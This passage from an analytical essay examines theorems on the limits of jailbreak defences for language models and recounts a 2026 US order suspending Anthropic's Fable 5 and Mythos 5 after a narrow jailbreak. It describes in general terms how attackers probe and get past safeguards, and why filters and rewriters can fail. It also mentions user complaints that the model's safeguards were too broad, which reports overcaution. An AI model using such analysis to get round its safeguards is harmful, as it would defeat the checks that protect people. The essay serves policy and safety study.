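A rewriter that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is continuous and complete. This amounts to refusing everything, and the requirement to leave safe prompts unchanged rules it out. Bhatt and colleagues show that even if the rewriter may alter a safe prompt as long as its harm score stays the same, some prompt will still end up exactly at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score may change by up to 0.05, some prompt at the threshold will still score at least 0.45 after rewriting, but a score of 0.45 counts as safe. Requiring only that safe prompts stay safe is too weak, because a rewriter that always returns the same safe prompt would satisfy it.

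Real services already accept refusing some safe prompts. Anthropic's updated classifier in 2025 slightly raised the refusal rate, which breaks the rule that every safe prompt must pass unchanged. The benefit of allowing a few such refusals depends on how many harmless requests are close to harmful ones, and the theorem doesn't provide that number.

Bhatt and colleagues proved a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't assume continuity. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is because it turns a harmful prompt into some safe prompt, and it also leaves that safe prompt unchanged.

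This is true of every refusal and is rarely a loss. If a system replaces a thousand different bomb requests with a single instruction to decline, the model's input no longer shows which one the user sent, but the model can decline without that information. Bhatt and colleagues themselves call this the mechanism of a complete defence rather than a failure of it. They note that any program looking for attacks therefore needs the prompts as they were before rewriting, which a developer can provide by keeping a log.

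These theorems also don't imply that failures are common. One guarantees that a region near the threshold has some volume, but in a space with many dimensions that volume can be negligible, and few users may ever write a prompt that falls in it. Bhatt and colleagues compare the work required of an attacker who improves a prompt step by step with that of a defender who has to check every cell of a grid. With 25 levels in each of ten dimensions, the defender must check about 10¹⁴ cells, while the attacker needs perhaps a hundred steps. But no trained safeguard works by checking cells one at a time, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a defence that generalizes from examples might avoid the problem.

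*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that filters that block prompts instead of rewriting them can't, in general, catch every harmful prompt if they are much weaker than the model they guard.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after NIST's announcement, the US Commerce Department used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer.

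The two sides describe the day differently in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m.

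According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter didn't explain the concern either. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

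Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Anthropic's defence relied on distinguishing narrow jailbreaks, which get a particular kind of request through, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance wasn't currently possible, and it disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions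 of people.

The experts Just Security quotes argued more about policy than about whether perfect resistance is possible. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off close allies from these models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the order as a significant step towards politicized, central control of computing, but he also thought Anthropic had encouraged such controls. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed "fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

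The most direct official view on whether perfect resistance is possible came from NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Within a single week, NIST announced that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails, and the department ordered a model offline after someone apparently found such a prompt. Vassilev's proof doesn't establish his claim, but the two positions are still hard to reconcile.

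Access returned on 1 July. Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, reports that this followed a review of the models' cybersecurity risks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique that prompted the order "in over 99% of cases".

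### Which standards are achievable

If one narrow jailbreak is enough reason to withdraw a model, the implied standard is that no prompt may ever get past its safeguards. Anthropic met that standard on 12 June, but only by switching the models off. The theorems show that a usable model cannot meet it only in certain cases: when the defence is a continuous rewriter that must leave every safe prompt unchanged, when a weak filter guards certain much stronger models, or when training leaves behind a bad source of the kind that Wolf and colleagues describe. A developer can instead combine abrupt refusals, a strong filter and checks on the finished answer, and nobody has proved that this combination must fail.

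In cybersecurity, however, there is a much simpler obstacle. Suppose two people send the model identical prompts, asking it to find the flaws in the same code. One of them maintains the software and the other plans to attack it. A system that sees only the prompt has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is world 1, because the input doesn't determine the right decision. Better training can't fix this, although checking who is asking might. The problem also helps explain why many users complained, as Anthropic acknowledged, that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

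The 99% figure is a different kind of standard because it sets a failure rate for one known technique. None of the theorems rules it out, and a regulator can test it. If 299 independent attempts with the technique all fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works less than once in a million attempts would take about three million failures in a row. But even a 1% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and the figure doesn't cover untried techniques.

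NIST's goal of making attacks require too many resources would also cover new techniques, and the theorems don't rule it out. A proof that a model meets this goal would probably need unproved assumptions, as proofs that encryption is secure do, and nobody has such a proof for a chat model. A regulator can at least record how much effort attacks have taken so far. The record for Fable 5 is mixed. Testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that people got around the model's restriction on helping with cyberattacks within days.
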